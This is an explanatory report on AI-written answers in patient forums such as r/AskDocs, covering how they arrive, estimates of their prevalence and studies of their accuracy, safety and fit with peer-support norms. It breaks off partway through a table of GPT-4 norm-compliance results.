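# AI Answers in Online Health Communities: Accuracy, Trust, Labelling and Moderation

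## How do AI answers get into patient forums, and how common are they?

An online health community is a forum, group or question-and-answer site where people exchange health information and support. Some cover a single illness, and others take any medical question. Patients and carers ask most of the questions. Replies come from people with the same illness, volunteer moderators and, on some sites, doctors and nurses.

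r/AskDocs is the best-known community of the medical kind. It is a subreddit, one of the topic communities on Reddit that set their own rules, and it had about 474,000 members in 2023. Anyone may answer a question there. Moderators check the credentials of members who say they are health professionals, and each reply from such a member then carries a tag with the level of credential, such as "physician". Exchanges are brief. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 exchanges from October 2022 in which a verified physician had replied. The average question ran to 180 words and the average reply to 52, and in 182 cases the physician answered once and that was all. The tag vouches for the person. It carries no information about how that person wrote the reply.

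On a forum run by the leading dementia charity in the United Kingdom, replies carry weight when they draw on first-hand experience of the illness. For *Exploring the Experiences of Moderators From an Asynchronous Online Dementia Support Forum*, Talbot and Coulson (2026) interviewed five of the forum's eleven moderators in early 2025. All five had cared for a relative with dementia, and they said they had first come to the forum lost and looking for help. They try to make sure that every post gets an answer and that newcomers get one quickly. One moderator recommended using phrases like "in my experience" rather than telling people what they must do.

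People have practical reasons for asking strangers about their health. In *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* (2026), Kim, Parkhouse and Leung read posts from r/AskDocs and r/ChatGPT and found members who faced high costs, insurance limits, long waits or great distances. One r/AskDocs member lived in a remote area and could not see a doctor at all. Others had seen several doctors and still had no explanation. People also look for things a consultation rarely provides, and in *What is the Landscape of Health-Related Information on Q&A Platforms?* (2026), Chen and Zhang list reassurance, relief from stigma and the company of someone who has been through it. A scoping review, *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, found that the quality of advice varied with the condition and with how much expert moderation a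 group had, so some forum advice was inaccurate before AI answers arrived.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Gemini, writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the question and what it has written so far, then adds a likely one and repeats. It learns these probabilities from enormous amounts of text, followed by further training towards answers that people rate highly. Some systems also search the web or check their work before replying, which removes some errors. But a fluent sentence can easily be false. Medical writing is full of firm, well-formed statements, so a model can give a wrong dose in the same assured tone as a right one.

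### Five ways in

Here, an AI answer is a reply written wholly or mostly by a language model, whoever posted it. If a person drafts a reply and has a chatbot suggest changes, the reply is AI-assisted, though the two kinds can look alike to readers.

The simplest route is for a member to paste in a chatbot's output. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (Feng He, 2026) describes this on House086, a Chinese forum for lymphoma patients and carers, where members posted AI-written summaries of new drugs and clinical trials that read like review articles but had no traceable citations. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators, mostly from large general subreddits. Five thought that much AI posting came from a good-natured wish to take part, and three mentioned people using a model to improve their English. Other posters wanted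 karma, the points Reddit awards for popular contributions, which can give them access to subreddits that require a minimum.

An automated account can post AI answers with no person involved, using a program that picks up new questions, sends them to a model and posts the replies. According to PPC Land's article *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, says Reddit's spam policy effectively removes accounts that generate replies this way in volume. Well-documented cases from health forums are lacking. The dementia moderators describe accounts that post ten one-word answers in quick succession and then a link. This looks like automation, but nobody has shown that a language model was involved, and a simple program could produce one-word answers without one.

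Some sites provide AI answers themselves. Reddit Answers composes replies from members' posts. House086 launched its own chatbot in 2024 and promoted it as a tool to help people read medical reports, but within a few months members and administrators had largely stopped mentioning it.

Sellers were a problem in patient forums before language models, which make their promotion easier. One House086 account recommended the same two AI tools in near-identical posts across 45 threads, many of them on unrelated subjects. It produced more than 80% of all mentions of those tools in the threads that Feng He collected. Feng He could not establish who ran the account or whether a model wrote the posts, but the repeated wording exposed the promotion. A seller can avoid leaving that clue by using a language model to word every post differently, in the voice of a grateful patient. Three of the moderators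 whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed had seen AI text in promotional campaigns by the summer of 2023.

In the last route, a member brings the AI text to the forum as part of a question. They have consulted a chatbot in private and want help with an answer that frightens or puzzles them. Kim and colleagues found r/AskDocs members doing this because the chatbot had contradicted their physician and they wanted a third opinion. People may write all the replies, and readers know a chatbot was involved when the member mentions it.

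| Route | Who knows that AI wrote the text | Who could label it |
|---|---|---|
| A member pastes a chatbot's reply | The member | The member; a moderator only on suspicion |
| An automated account posts | The operator | The operator; the platform, if posting patterns expose the account |
| The platform adds its own answer | The platform | The platform, every time |
| A seller poses as a patient | The seller | The seller, who will not; moderators can only remove the post |
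| A member brings chatbot output for discussion | The member, and everyone else once told | The member, usually in the post itself |

A platform can reliably label the answers its own AI generates, but labels on other AI answers depend on the poster's honesty. Sellers and people who run spam accounts have the most to lose by disclosing AI use. Some communities still ask for disclosure. For example, r/suboxone, a subreddit about a medicine for opioid dependence, has a rule encouraging members to disclose AI use, as Mittal, Kasson and colleagues note in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026).

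### Counting text that nobody has labelled

Most AI answers carry no label, so researchers use detectors to estimate how many there are. Some detectors, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, run a text through a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds produce a score, so to get a percentage, researchers have to choose a cut-off and count the texts that score above it.

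That count is not yet the answer. Suppose a share p of comments is AI-written, the detector catches a fraction s of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction e of human comments. The share it flags is then

f = p·s + (1 − p)·e, which gives p = (f − e) / (s − e).

In an invented but plausible example, a detector catches 70% of AI text and flags 5% of a forum's comments. If it wrongly flags 2% of human writing, the true share of AI comments is about 4.4%. If it wrongly flags 4%, the true share is about 1.5%. When AI text is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate outweighs other sources of error.

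The rate at which detectors mistake human writing for AI text is hard to pin down because it depends on who is writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports the results of running a detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, some of them written before 2020, when hardly anyone had access to a model that could write a post. The detector flagged 1.7% of posts overall, 1.9% among writers who were probably autistic and 1.5% among the rest. Some of the later posts may really have been AI-generated. Still, 1.7% is about as large as many estimates of AI text on Reddit, and many people on patient forums write unusually because they are ill, distressed or working in a second language.

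The most careful correction for detector error so far is for the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated their detectors' false positive rate using pages from before 2022 and their false negative rate using texts of known origin, and let both rates vary with features such as language. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This figure covers business websites as well as online conversation, and includes pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so it should not be applied to patient forums.

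The figures for Reddit are lower. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on about nine million comments posted in 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024, with a very strict cut-off of 0.99 to limit false positives. AI text was marginal in most subreddits, with monthly peaks such as 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.3% in r/askscience that July. Relaxing the cut-off to 0.95 doubled the overall estimate, so any single figure is uncertain. The r/teenagers figure is especially doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT was released. The researchers found those comments repetitive and short of punctuation and attributed them to primitive text generators, but careless typing by teenagers seems at least as likely.

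In newer figures from Pangram, covering April to June 2026, the company's detector classed 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13% of longer ones, The Decoder reported in *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. The posts were those that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past after agreeing to share their results, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam, browsing data suggests*. The sample therefore reflects the reading habits of people who install an AI detector, and Pangram sells that detector. Still, these are the most recent figures for Reddit, and the difference between short and long posts matters because most forum replies are short.

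### What is known about health forums

There is no reliable estimate of the share of answers in health communities that come from AI. Two of the Reddit studies give low figures, but both could miss many AI answers.

La Cava and colleagues found minimal AI activity in r/mentalhealth and r/SuicideWatch. Their summary lists "social support" among the categories where AI text was more common, which readers could easily mistake for a finding about patients. But that category also includes r/GetMotivated and r/malefashionadvice, and its highest peak was in the fashion forum.

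Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided a cut-off by comparing average detector scores in 2021–22 and 2024–25. They asked whether scores had risen faster in advice communities, including r/AskDocs, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting, a comparison that cancels out any constant bias in the detector. In questions and other opening posts, AI text had grown 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. In comments, where the answers are, they found no faster growth. The better of their two detectors gave a difference of −0.5 points, with a margin from −3.0 to +2.2. In a separate group of support communities, including r/depression, r/BipolarReddit, r/stopdrinking and r/dating_advice, the difference in comments was about one point.

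This is only partly reassuring. The comparison measures relative growth, so it would miss an increase that was equal in r/AskDocs and r/knitting. It also pools r/AskDocs with forums on tax, car repair and spreadsheets. The most serious problem is that the detectors were poor at recognising text from some models. Ibrahim and Zaki had four models write replies to real Reddit posts and measured how often a detector scored an AI reply above a human one, where chance would give 50%. The better detector did so 94% of the time for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4, but 77% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70% for GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, which was too low for the researchers to use. Replies from models like those could have become much more common in the comments without being detected.

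Both studies also excluded short texts, so they would miss many replies like those physicians write on r/AskDocs. La Cava and colleagues scored only texts of at least 250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or somewhat under 200 words. Physicians' replies in the r/AskDocs sample averaged 52 words. Ibrahim and Zaki set a lower minimum of 200 characters, perhaps 35 words, but a quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. Neither study covered forums outside Reddit, such as the dementia charity's forum or House086.

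Researchers can count only the fifth route without a detector, because members announce it. Threads about AI on House086 went from fewer than two a month in 2023 and 2024 to more than 17 a month from January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular. On r/AskDocs, Kim and colleagues found 119 posts in the year to October 2025 in which people described using a chatbot for their own or a relative's health. Their search caught only posts that named a common chatbot or used the phrase "generative AI", and it missed posts that members or moderators had since deleted, so the real number is higher. For the unannounced routes, the best available guess is Pangram's 3% for short posts on Reddit as a whole, which nobody has yet tested on a patient forum.

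## Are AI answers to patients' questions as accurate and safe as clinicians' answers?

Health professionals who compare chatbots' answers with doctors' replies on forums usually prefer the chatbots' answers. They did so in 2022, with a now-obsolete model, and again with the models of 2025. This is decent evidence that a chatbot writes fuller and often more accurate replies than volunteers who have little time, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. A comparison of 50 or 200 questions can easily miss an error that would injure one patient in a hundred, and raters who see only the post cannot tell what the patient left out.

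### Chatbots against doctors on forums

The best-known comparison uses the 195 exchanges that Ayers and colleagues collected from r/AskDocs. In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they entered each question into a new ChatGPT session, which ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals read each question with both replies, in random order and with phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They chose the better reply and graded both for quality and empathy on five-point scales.

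The raters preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of the 585 judgements. By their average grades, 78.5% of the chatbot's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', and 2.6% were less than acceptable, compared with 27.2% of the physicians'. For empathy, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies and 4.6% of the physicians' received one of the top two grades. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52.

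GPT-3.5 is several generations out of date, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) come closest to an update in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. On 3 June 2025 they collected the 50 newest health questions on r/AskDocs, each with its most upvoted reply from a member tagged as a physician. That August they put the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors then rated all 150 replies in ten domains: accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coercion. They used a four-point scale, with no neutral option, to show how far they agreed that a reply met the standard in each domain.

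Raters agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers met the standard more than 90% of the time in nine of the ten domains, all except referencing. GPT-5 passed 90% in seven, falling short on referencing, empathy and recognising uncertainty. For physicians' replies, at least 45% of ratings were negative in each of nine domains. Accuracy and safety are both among the ten domains, so at least one of them drew that many negative ratings. Physicians scored significantly worse than the models in every domain except referencing, where they did about as well as the two models combined. GPT-5 scored significantly worse than Gemini on referencing, though raters often judged that standard irrelevant to the question.

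A mark of 90% still allows for many faults. In written comments on the r/AskDocs replies, raters most often complained of factual errors or incorrect statements (40 times). They also noted 35 cases of irrelevant or wordy material and 22 failures to ask for clarification. The paper gives these counts for all the replies together, so it is unclear how many of the factual errors came from the models.

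*MedBot vs RealDoc* (Weber, Noll and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from two models with those of physicians on EXABO, a European question-and-answer site for rare lung diseases. These physicians belong to an expert advisory board, so they are harder to match than the doctors on r/AskDocs, who answer questions on any topic. The study used 103 questions from the site's archive, most of them in German. The models were GPT-4 and BioMistral 7B, a much smaller open model that was trained on medical papers and can run on a hospital's own computers. Four physicians with no connection to the site graded every answer from 1 to 5.

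| Mean grade | GPT-4 | Physicians | BioMistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.24 | 3.70 | 3.25 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.38 | 4.02 | 3.64 |
| Relevance | 4.22 | 3.72 | 3.38 |
| Empathy | 3.57 | 2.98 | 2.84 |

GPT-4 did better than the experts, who did better than the small model on every measure except empathy, where the difference could be due to chance. The quality of AI answers therefore depends on the model, and forum readers cannot tell which model wrote an unlabelled answer.

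The researchers helped GPT-4 by giving it documents on the relevant diseases from Orphanet, a rare-disease database. These included contact details for specialists, which many EXABO users ask for. The physicians had also written their answers between 2019 and 2024, but the raters judged correctness by the medical standards of summer 2024. They may therefore have marked down some older answers for advice that was sound when the physician gave it.

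### Why the doctors' replies score so badly

None of these physicians was treating the person who asked. A volunteer on r/AskDocs has no medical record to consult, cannot examine anyone and usually writes once. Cornelisse and colleagues state that they included the physicians' replies as examples of what the public can find, not as a benchmark of clinical care. The researchers did not know the physicians' specialties or experience. The studies do establish that chatbots write better replies than doctors post on Reddit in their spare time. That is a fair comparison for people asking on Reddit, who would otherwise get a volunteer's reply, if a doctor answers at all, but it has little bearing on whether to trust a chatbot over one's own doctor.

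The chatbots also benefit from writing longer replies. OMNI's raters started each domain at the lowest grade and moved up only if the reply avoided the listed faults, so one serious omission could keep its grade low. A 40-word reply leaves out a lot, and it may be correct yet fail on safety because it gives no advice on follow-up.

Ayers and colleagues tried to check how much the length of replies mattered. The preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 71.4% when they kept only physicians' replies longer than the median, and to 62.0% when they kept only the longest quarter. But the longest quarter starts at about 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average, so they never compared replies of equal length. Doctors who write longer replies may also differ in other ways, such as knowing more about the problem.

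One of the published exchanges shows raters preferring the reply that they had graded lower for quality. Someone had run into a metal bar, had a lump on the head and a headache, and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the person to rush to an emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. The raters gave this reply a mean of 4.67 for quality, against 4.33 for the chatbot's. All three still preferred the chatbot's answer, which was longer and which they found much more empathetic. (Doctors' grades for empathy are also a poor guide to whether a patient would feel supported.)

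Polished writing can also lead raters to miss a mistake. In another exchange, the chatbot advised someone who had swallowed a toothpick to contact a health care provider about any pain or vomiting, but added that without symptoms it was safe to assume that the toothpick had passed. That is too confident, because a toothpick can pierce the bowel days or weeks after being swallowed. The raters gave the answer 4.67 for quality, and all preferred it to the physician's. The physician's reply was offhand but included useful advice to mention the toothpick at the emergency room if stomach ache developed.

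A longer answer can still omit the point that matters. For *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025), Vedder, Blank and colleagues collected 200 patient questions about weight-loss surgery, 41 of them from support groups, and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. One patient asked about taking cefuroxime, an antibiotic, after an operation. The specialist explained that bypass surgery can reduce the absorption of medicines but that enough cefuroxime should still be absorbed. GPT-4o answered that the drug was usually fine for people without allergies, should be taken as directed and could have side effects. Its answer left out absorption, the one issue that makes the question different for someone who has had this surgery.

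Raters may also guess which reply came from a machine. Cornelisse and colleagues hid the models' names but kept each reply's formatting and links, and a formatted chatbot answer doesn't look much like a typical Reddit comment. Their raters were investigators on the study, and the raters in the 2022 comparison were coauthors of the paper. This doesn't prove bias, but it makes bias harder to rule out.

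The EXABO study did the best job of keeping raters from recognising AI answers. Weber and colleagues did not tell the raters that AI was involved, removed names and apologies from the physicians' answers, and kept raters from seeing answers to the same question side by side. Afterwards, the raters described a spectrum of quality rather than distinct groups of answers. GPT-4 still came first, so raters' bias towards or against answers they know are AI-generated cannot explain the whole result.

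Another weakness is that doctors disagree about what a good answer is. Cornelisse and colleagues tried their rubric on four tasks, including r/AskDocs, and across these tasks two raters gave the same reply the same grade in only 31% to 53% of cases. Agreement rises to between 59% and 80% if grades are counted only as positive or negative. The EXABO raters agreed somewhat more, with a reliability coefficient of 0.73 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. With this much noise, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two good models means little. The physicians' deficit on r/AskDocs is too large to be noise, but "accurate" in these studies means only that most of a small panel judged the answer accurate.

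### Rare errors in a good average

An average grade is a poor instrument for safety. Suppose that every answer a model gives earns a 4, except for one in a hundred that is dangerous and earns a 1. The average falls from 4.00 to 3.97, which nobody would notice. A small sample will often contain no dangerous answer at all. If a share r of a model's answers is dangerous, the chance that n answers include none is

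(1 − r)ⁿ.

If 1% of answers are dangerous, a set of 50 questions has a 61% chance of producing no dangerous answers, and a set of 195 has a 14% chance. These figures assume that raters recognise every dangerous answer, and the toothpick example suggests that they don't.

In Vedder and colleagues' study of weight-loss surgery, an independent specialist who did not know who had written each answer judged that 13 of GPT-4o's 200 answers needed correcting, against 9 of the human experts', a difference well within chance. But one of GPT-4o's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. A single case in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 3%, a range wide enough to matter on a busy forum. Patients who rated the answers without knowing their source preferred GPT-4o's by 64.9% to 18.5%, even though the set included the potentially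 dangerous one. Some GPT-4 answers on EXABO also received one of the two lowest grades for correctness. Raters were told to reserve the lowest grade for grave mistakes that could affect a patient's health.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

Measuring rare errors requires a purpose-built test, and the most thorough so far is NOHARM. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They altered the details to protect the patients, kept 100 cases across ten specialties, and made ten variants of each by changing facts that should not affect the advice.

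For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a scan, starting a medicine or warning about a symptom, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, scored each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or above means a doctor should recommend the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or below means a doctor should not recommend it, so doing so is an error of commission. Actions with scores in between are considered uncertain, and neither recommending nor omitting them counts as harm.

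Ratings farther from the middle of the scale mean more severe potential harm, with 3 or 7 being mild, 2 or 8 moderate, and 1 or 9 severe. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as moderate. A separate language model checks each AI system's written advice against the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

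The July 2026 version covers 20 recent language models and four search-based tools for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing in every case. This carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than inaction, though the worst was only modestly better.

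The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. They search medical literature and guidelines before answering, which forum members' usual chatbots may or may not do. AMBOSS, which sells one of the tools, says in a press release, *Independent benchmark* (2026), that the 2.9% error rate was its own product's. Phull (2026), the medical chief of a rival vendor, reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's tool also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives no figures. Both companies have an interest in the ranking, though it fits what the researchers found. Someone who pastes a general chatbot's reply into a forum should not expect an error rate as low as 2.9%.

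Models can give very different advice on the same case. In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, a cancer drug, after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, involving the oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and explained how to premedicate for it. Gemini gave the weaker advice on this hard case, although its answers to everyday questions on r/AskDocs satisfied doctors in nine of ten domains.

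The benchmark's main score weighs errors by severity, with weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe actions. Recall is the total weight of the appropriate actions that a model mentioned, divided by the total weight of all the appropriate actions in the case. For example, if a case has one severe and three mild appropriate actions, an answer that mentions only the three mild ones has a recall of 3/27, or 11%. Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. Nearly all the models did worse on recall than on precision. Most of what they recommended was appropriate, but they left out too much.

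Omissions are harder for readers to catch than false statements because an omission leaves them nothing to look up. Graders struggle with omissions too. *IatroBench* (2026) is a benchmark that scores harm from omissions separately from harm from false statements, and its evaluations tagged the reason for each missed action. Of 329 responses tagged as having nothing missed, 98 had at least one missed action in the same evaluation. The benchmark also treats useless caution as an omission, so a model scores badly if it sends people to a service they have said they cannot use. This is a risk on forums, where some people ask because they cannot reach a doctor.

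There are good reasons to treat the 24.6% as an upper limit on harm. It describes what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. The automated grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle in person. General models did better when the researchers' prompt asked for complete advice, which an ordinary user is unlikely to request.

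NOHARM includes a much fairer test of doctors than any of the forum comparisons. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians in the United States each write plans for six of the cases. For two they could use only conventional references, for two they also had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. Doctors and models were scored on the same rubric. Doctors scored higher with access to AI, but still below leading models used alone. Doctors and models were both asked for complete advice, so the doctors' lower scores do not simply reflect a different task.

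The best current models probably outperform a generalist physician at giving written advice on difficult outpatient cases when the facts are laid out. The people who judged what was correct were mostly specialists, and the study doesn't show any model outperforming specialists. Physicians who had GPT-5.4 often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. A doctor who writes an AI-assisted reply on a forum could also benefit from combining their own advice with the model's, but could lose that benefit by leaving out good suggestions.

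These results do not transfer directly to forum posts. A doctor wrote each NOHARM case for another doctor, choosing the history and test results that seemed relevant from a medical record. Specialists then checked the case, and the researchers added details where it was unclear. The answer went to someone who could order the tests. On a forum, the patient decides what to mention without knowing what matters, and the person reading the answer cannot order tests or prescribe anything. Forum questions are often medically simpler, which should make severe errors rarer, but they also contain less information, which should make severe errors more common. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

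### When the post leaves out the fact that matters

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes on a forum that his knee has hurt since he spent a weekend digging, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a week. He adds that he has no allergies and has never had an ulcer. He does not mention apixaban, a blood thinner he takes for an irregular heartbeat, because he sees no connection with his knee. Taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding.

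One reply is based on the assumption that the man's post includes everything relevant. It states that most healthy adults can take ibuprofen for several days, gives the usual dose, and recommends taking it with food, resting the knee, and seeing a doctor if the pain persists. This advice fits the details in his post, but it is dangerous for him because of what he left out.

Another reply asks what other medicines he takes, naming blood thinners, and whether he has had kidney or heart trouble. It explains that ibuprofen may be unsafe if he takes blood thinners or has had either problem. It suggests that in the meantime he take paracetamol at the dose on the packet, which suits most people, and talk to a pharmacist. Naming blood thinners matters because a man who thinks of apixaban as his heart pill may not think it relevant unless prompted.

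More medical knowledge would not have made the first reply safe. Suppose that 5% of the people who would write exactly this post take a blood thinner. The post doesn't show who they are, so a reply that simply approves ibuprofen is unsafe for 5% of these people, whether a professor of medicine or a chatbot writes it. The responder can reduce that share only by asking about blood thinners, advising everyone against ibuprofen, or listing the exceptions. Long chatbot answers often do list exceptions, which is a real advantage over a 17-word reply, but the list has to include the right exception and the reader has to recognise that it applies to them.

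This problem also undermines the forum comparisons. The raters read the same post as the chatbot and the doctor, so they would not have known that the man took apixaban and would have given the first reply high marks for accuracy. Their ratings therefore can't reveal errors caused by a missing fact. To detect such errors, researchers need cases in which they know all the facts but let the person asking describe the situation.

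Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Some could consult one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

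The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The figures fall from the first column to the second because the facts had to come through a layperson. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants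 described the symptoms of the brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost when participants used the models' replies. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers named a relevant condition, even though the models had usually mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than participants with a model. Participants with a model chose the right level of care, which matters most for safety, less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Whether people can spot and reject a wrong answer depends partly on how much they trust it.

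Newer models may well ask better questions than these three did, and real patients might describe their pain more fully than participants acting out a scenario, or be too frightened to describe it well. Still, Bean and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better test scores alone will close the gap. When they replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A model playing a patient has access to the whole scenario and relays the facts more reliably than people do.

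The problem is worse on a forum in one respect, because the seeker usually can't go back and forth with the chatbot as the participants could. A member who pastes a chatbot's reply usually gives the seeker a single answer. If that reply ends with a question about other medicines, the seeker's response goes to the member, who has to pass it to the chatbot or know what to do with it. If an automated account posted the reply, the account may never process the response.

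Volunteer doctors are not much better placed to get the missing facts, since they seldom write a second time. Asking for them also carries risk, because a worried person may not come back to answer and some problems cannot wait. For example, one r/AskDocs member had splashed bleach in an eye, and the right reply starts with advice to rinse it. For most posts, the safest single reply gives advice that is sound whatever the missing facts turn out to be, and lists the facts that would change it. Replies earn credit for this in OMNI under recognising uncertainty, one of the three domains in which GPT-5 fell short.

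## Can AI give the support that patients seek from one another?

People outside the conversation usually rate language models' comforting replies above those written by forum members, and even by therapists. But some of the support patients give one another depends on who is replying. A model has never been ill or cared for anyone, so any personal history in its reply is invented. AI may be more useful as a writing aid for people who do have that experience, although the trials of such aids were short and did not track how the people seeking support fared.

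### What peers offer besides information

A member of an opioid-recovery subreddit asked whether anyone else regretted starting methadone, a long-term treatment for opioid dependence, instead of quitting outright. As Mittal and colleagues paraphrase it, a highly rated reply came from someone who had been homeless before methadone and now had an apartment, four cats and a dog. The reply contains very little medical information. It helps because someone with the same illness really did take the same treatment and is glad of it, and the member who asked can find out from that person what the first months were like.

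Fiesler (2024), in *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, argues that people ask a group rather than a search engine because they want lived experience, or a human reaction such as sympathy or outrage. Fiesler, who studies online communities and has type 1 diabetes, follows Facebook groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask what a reading means or how to handle a bad night. The answers tend to come with some version of "We've all been there." Fiesler also retells a story from Howard Rheingold's 1993 book about an early online community. Rheingold asked the group about a tick on his baby's scalp and had solved the problem before the paediatrician called back. The speed impressed him, and so did the security of knowing that real parents, nurses and doctors were there at any hour.

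Personal accounts are also a kind of evidence. If twenty members describe how long their withdrawal lasted, the person asking has a small, unscientific survey. It over-represents people who like to post, but every answer describes a real experience. If an AI invents an account, the survey includes an experience nobody had. Models also tend to write what is typical of their training text, so a few invented accounts could make the usual story look more universal than it is.

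People in recovery forums want their peers to correct them and encourage them to change course, as well as comfort them. Members who have been through treatment can do this with some authority. Some remember a person's earlier posts or offer to keep talking in private. A single pasted AI reply offers none of this unless the person who pasted it stays in the conversation.

### Testing GPT-4 against community norms

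In March 2026, Mittal and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of whether AI answers fit into such a community. They had GPT-4 reply to 17,341 requests for support posted in five subreddits about recovery from opioid use: r/OpiatesRecovery, r/Suboxone, r/Methadone, r/Opiates and r/OpiatesWithdrawal. The posts date from January 2018 to September 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers then checked GPT-4's replies against a list of community norms.

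The researchers built their list of norms from three sources. The subreddits had 42 written rules between them. The researchers discarded those that did not concern written replies and grouped the rest into six norms, such as respecting anonymity and not prescribing treatment. For unwritten norms, they picked 50 posts and compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring comments on each to see what members seemed to reward. Finally, they found 61 relevant papers in the research literature. Merging the three sources gave 25 norms. They could test 21, because the other four, such as remembering earlier conversations, don't apply to a single reply.

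Checking 17,341 replies against 21 norms by hand was impractical, so the researchers used another model, Llama 3 70B, to classify whether each reply followed each norm. They gave it a definition of each norm, and sometimes examples. To test its accuracy, they labelled 50 replies per norm by hand. The last column below gives the model's F1 score on those replies, where 1 means it matched the human labels perfectly.

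| Norm | GPT-4 replies that followed it | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Respect anonymity | 94.37% | 0.94 |
| Avoid overloading the seeker with information | 85.24% | 0.76 |
| Reflect the seeker's thoughts back | 80.77% | 0.86 |
| Use the community's own terms | 80.42% | 0.81 |
| Validate the seeker's feelings | 75.03% | 0.76 |
| Combat stigma | 71.16% | 0.75 |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 65.01% | 0.74 |
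| Instil hope | 60.27% | 0.95 |
| Match the support to what the seeker needs | about 60% | 0.95 |
| Point to others who can help | 39.03% | 0.74 |
| Share lived experience | 30.02% | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | 5.14% | 0.70 |

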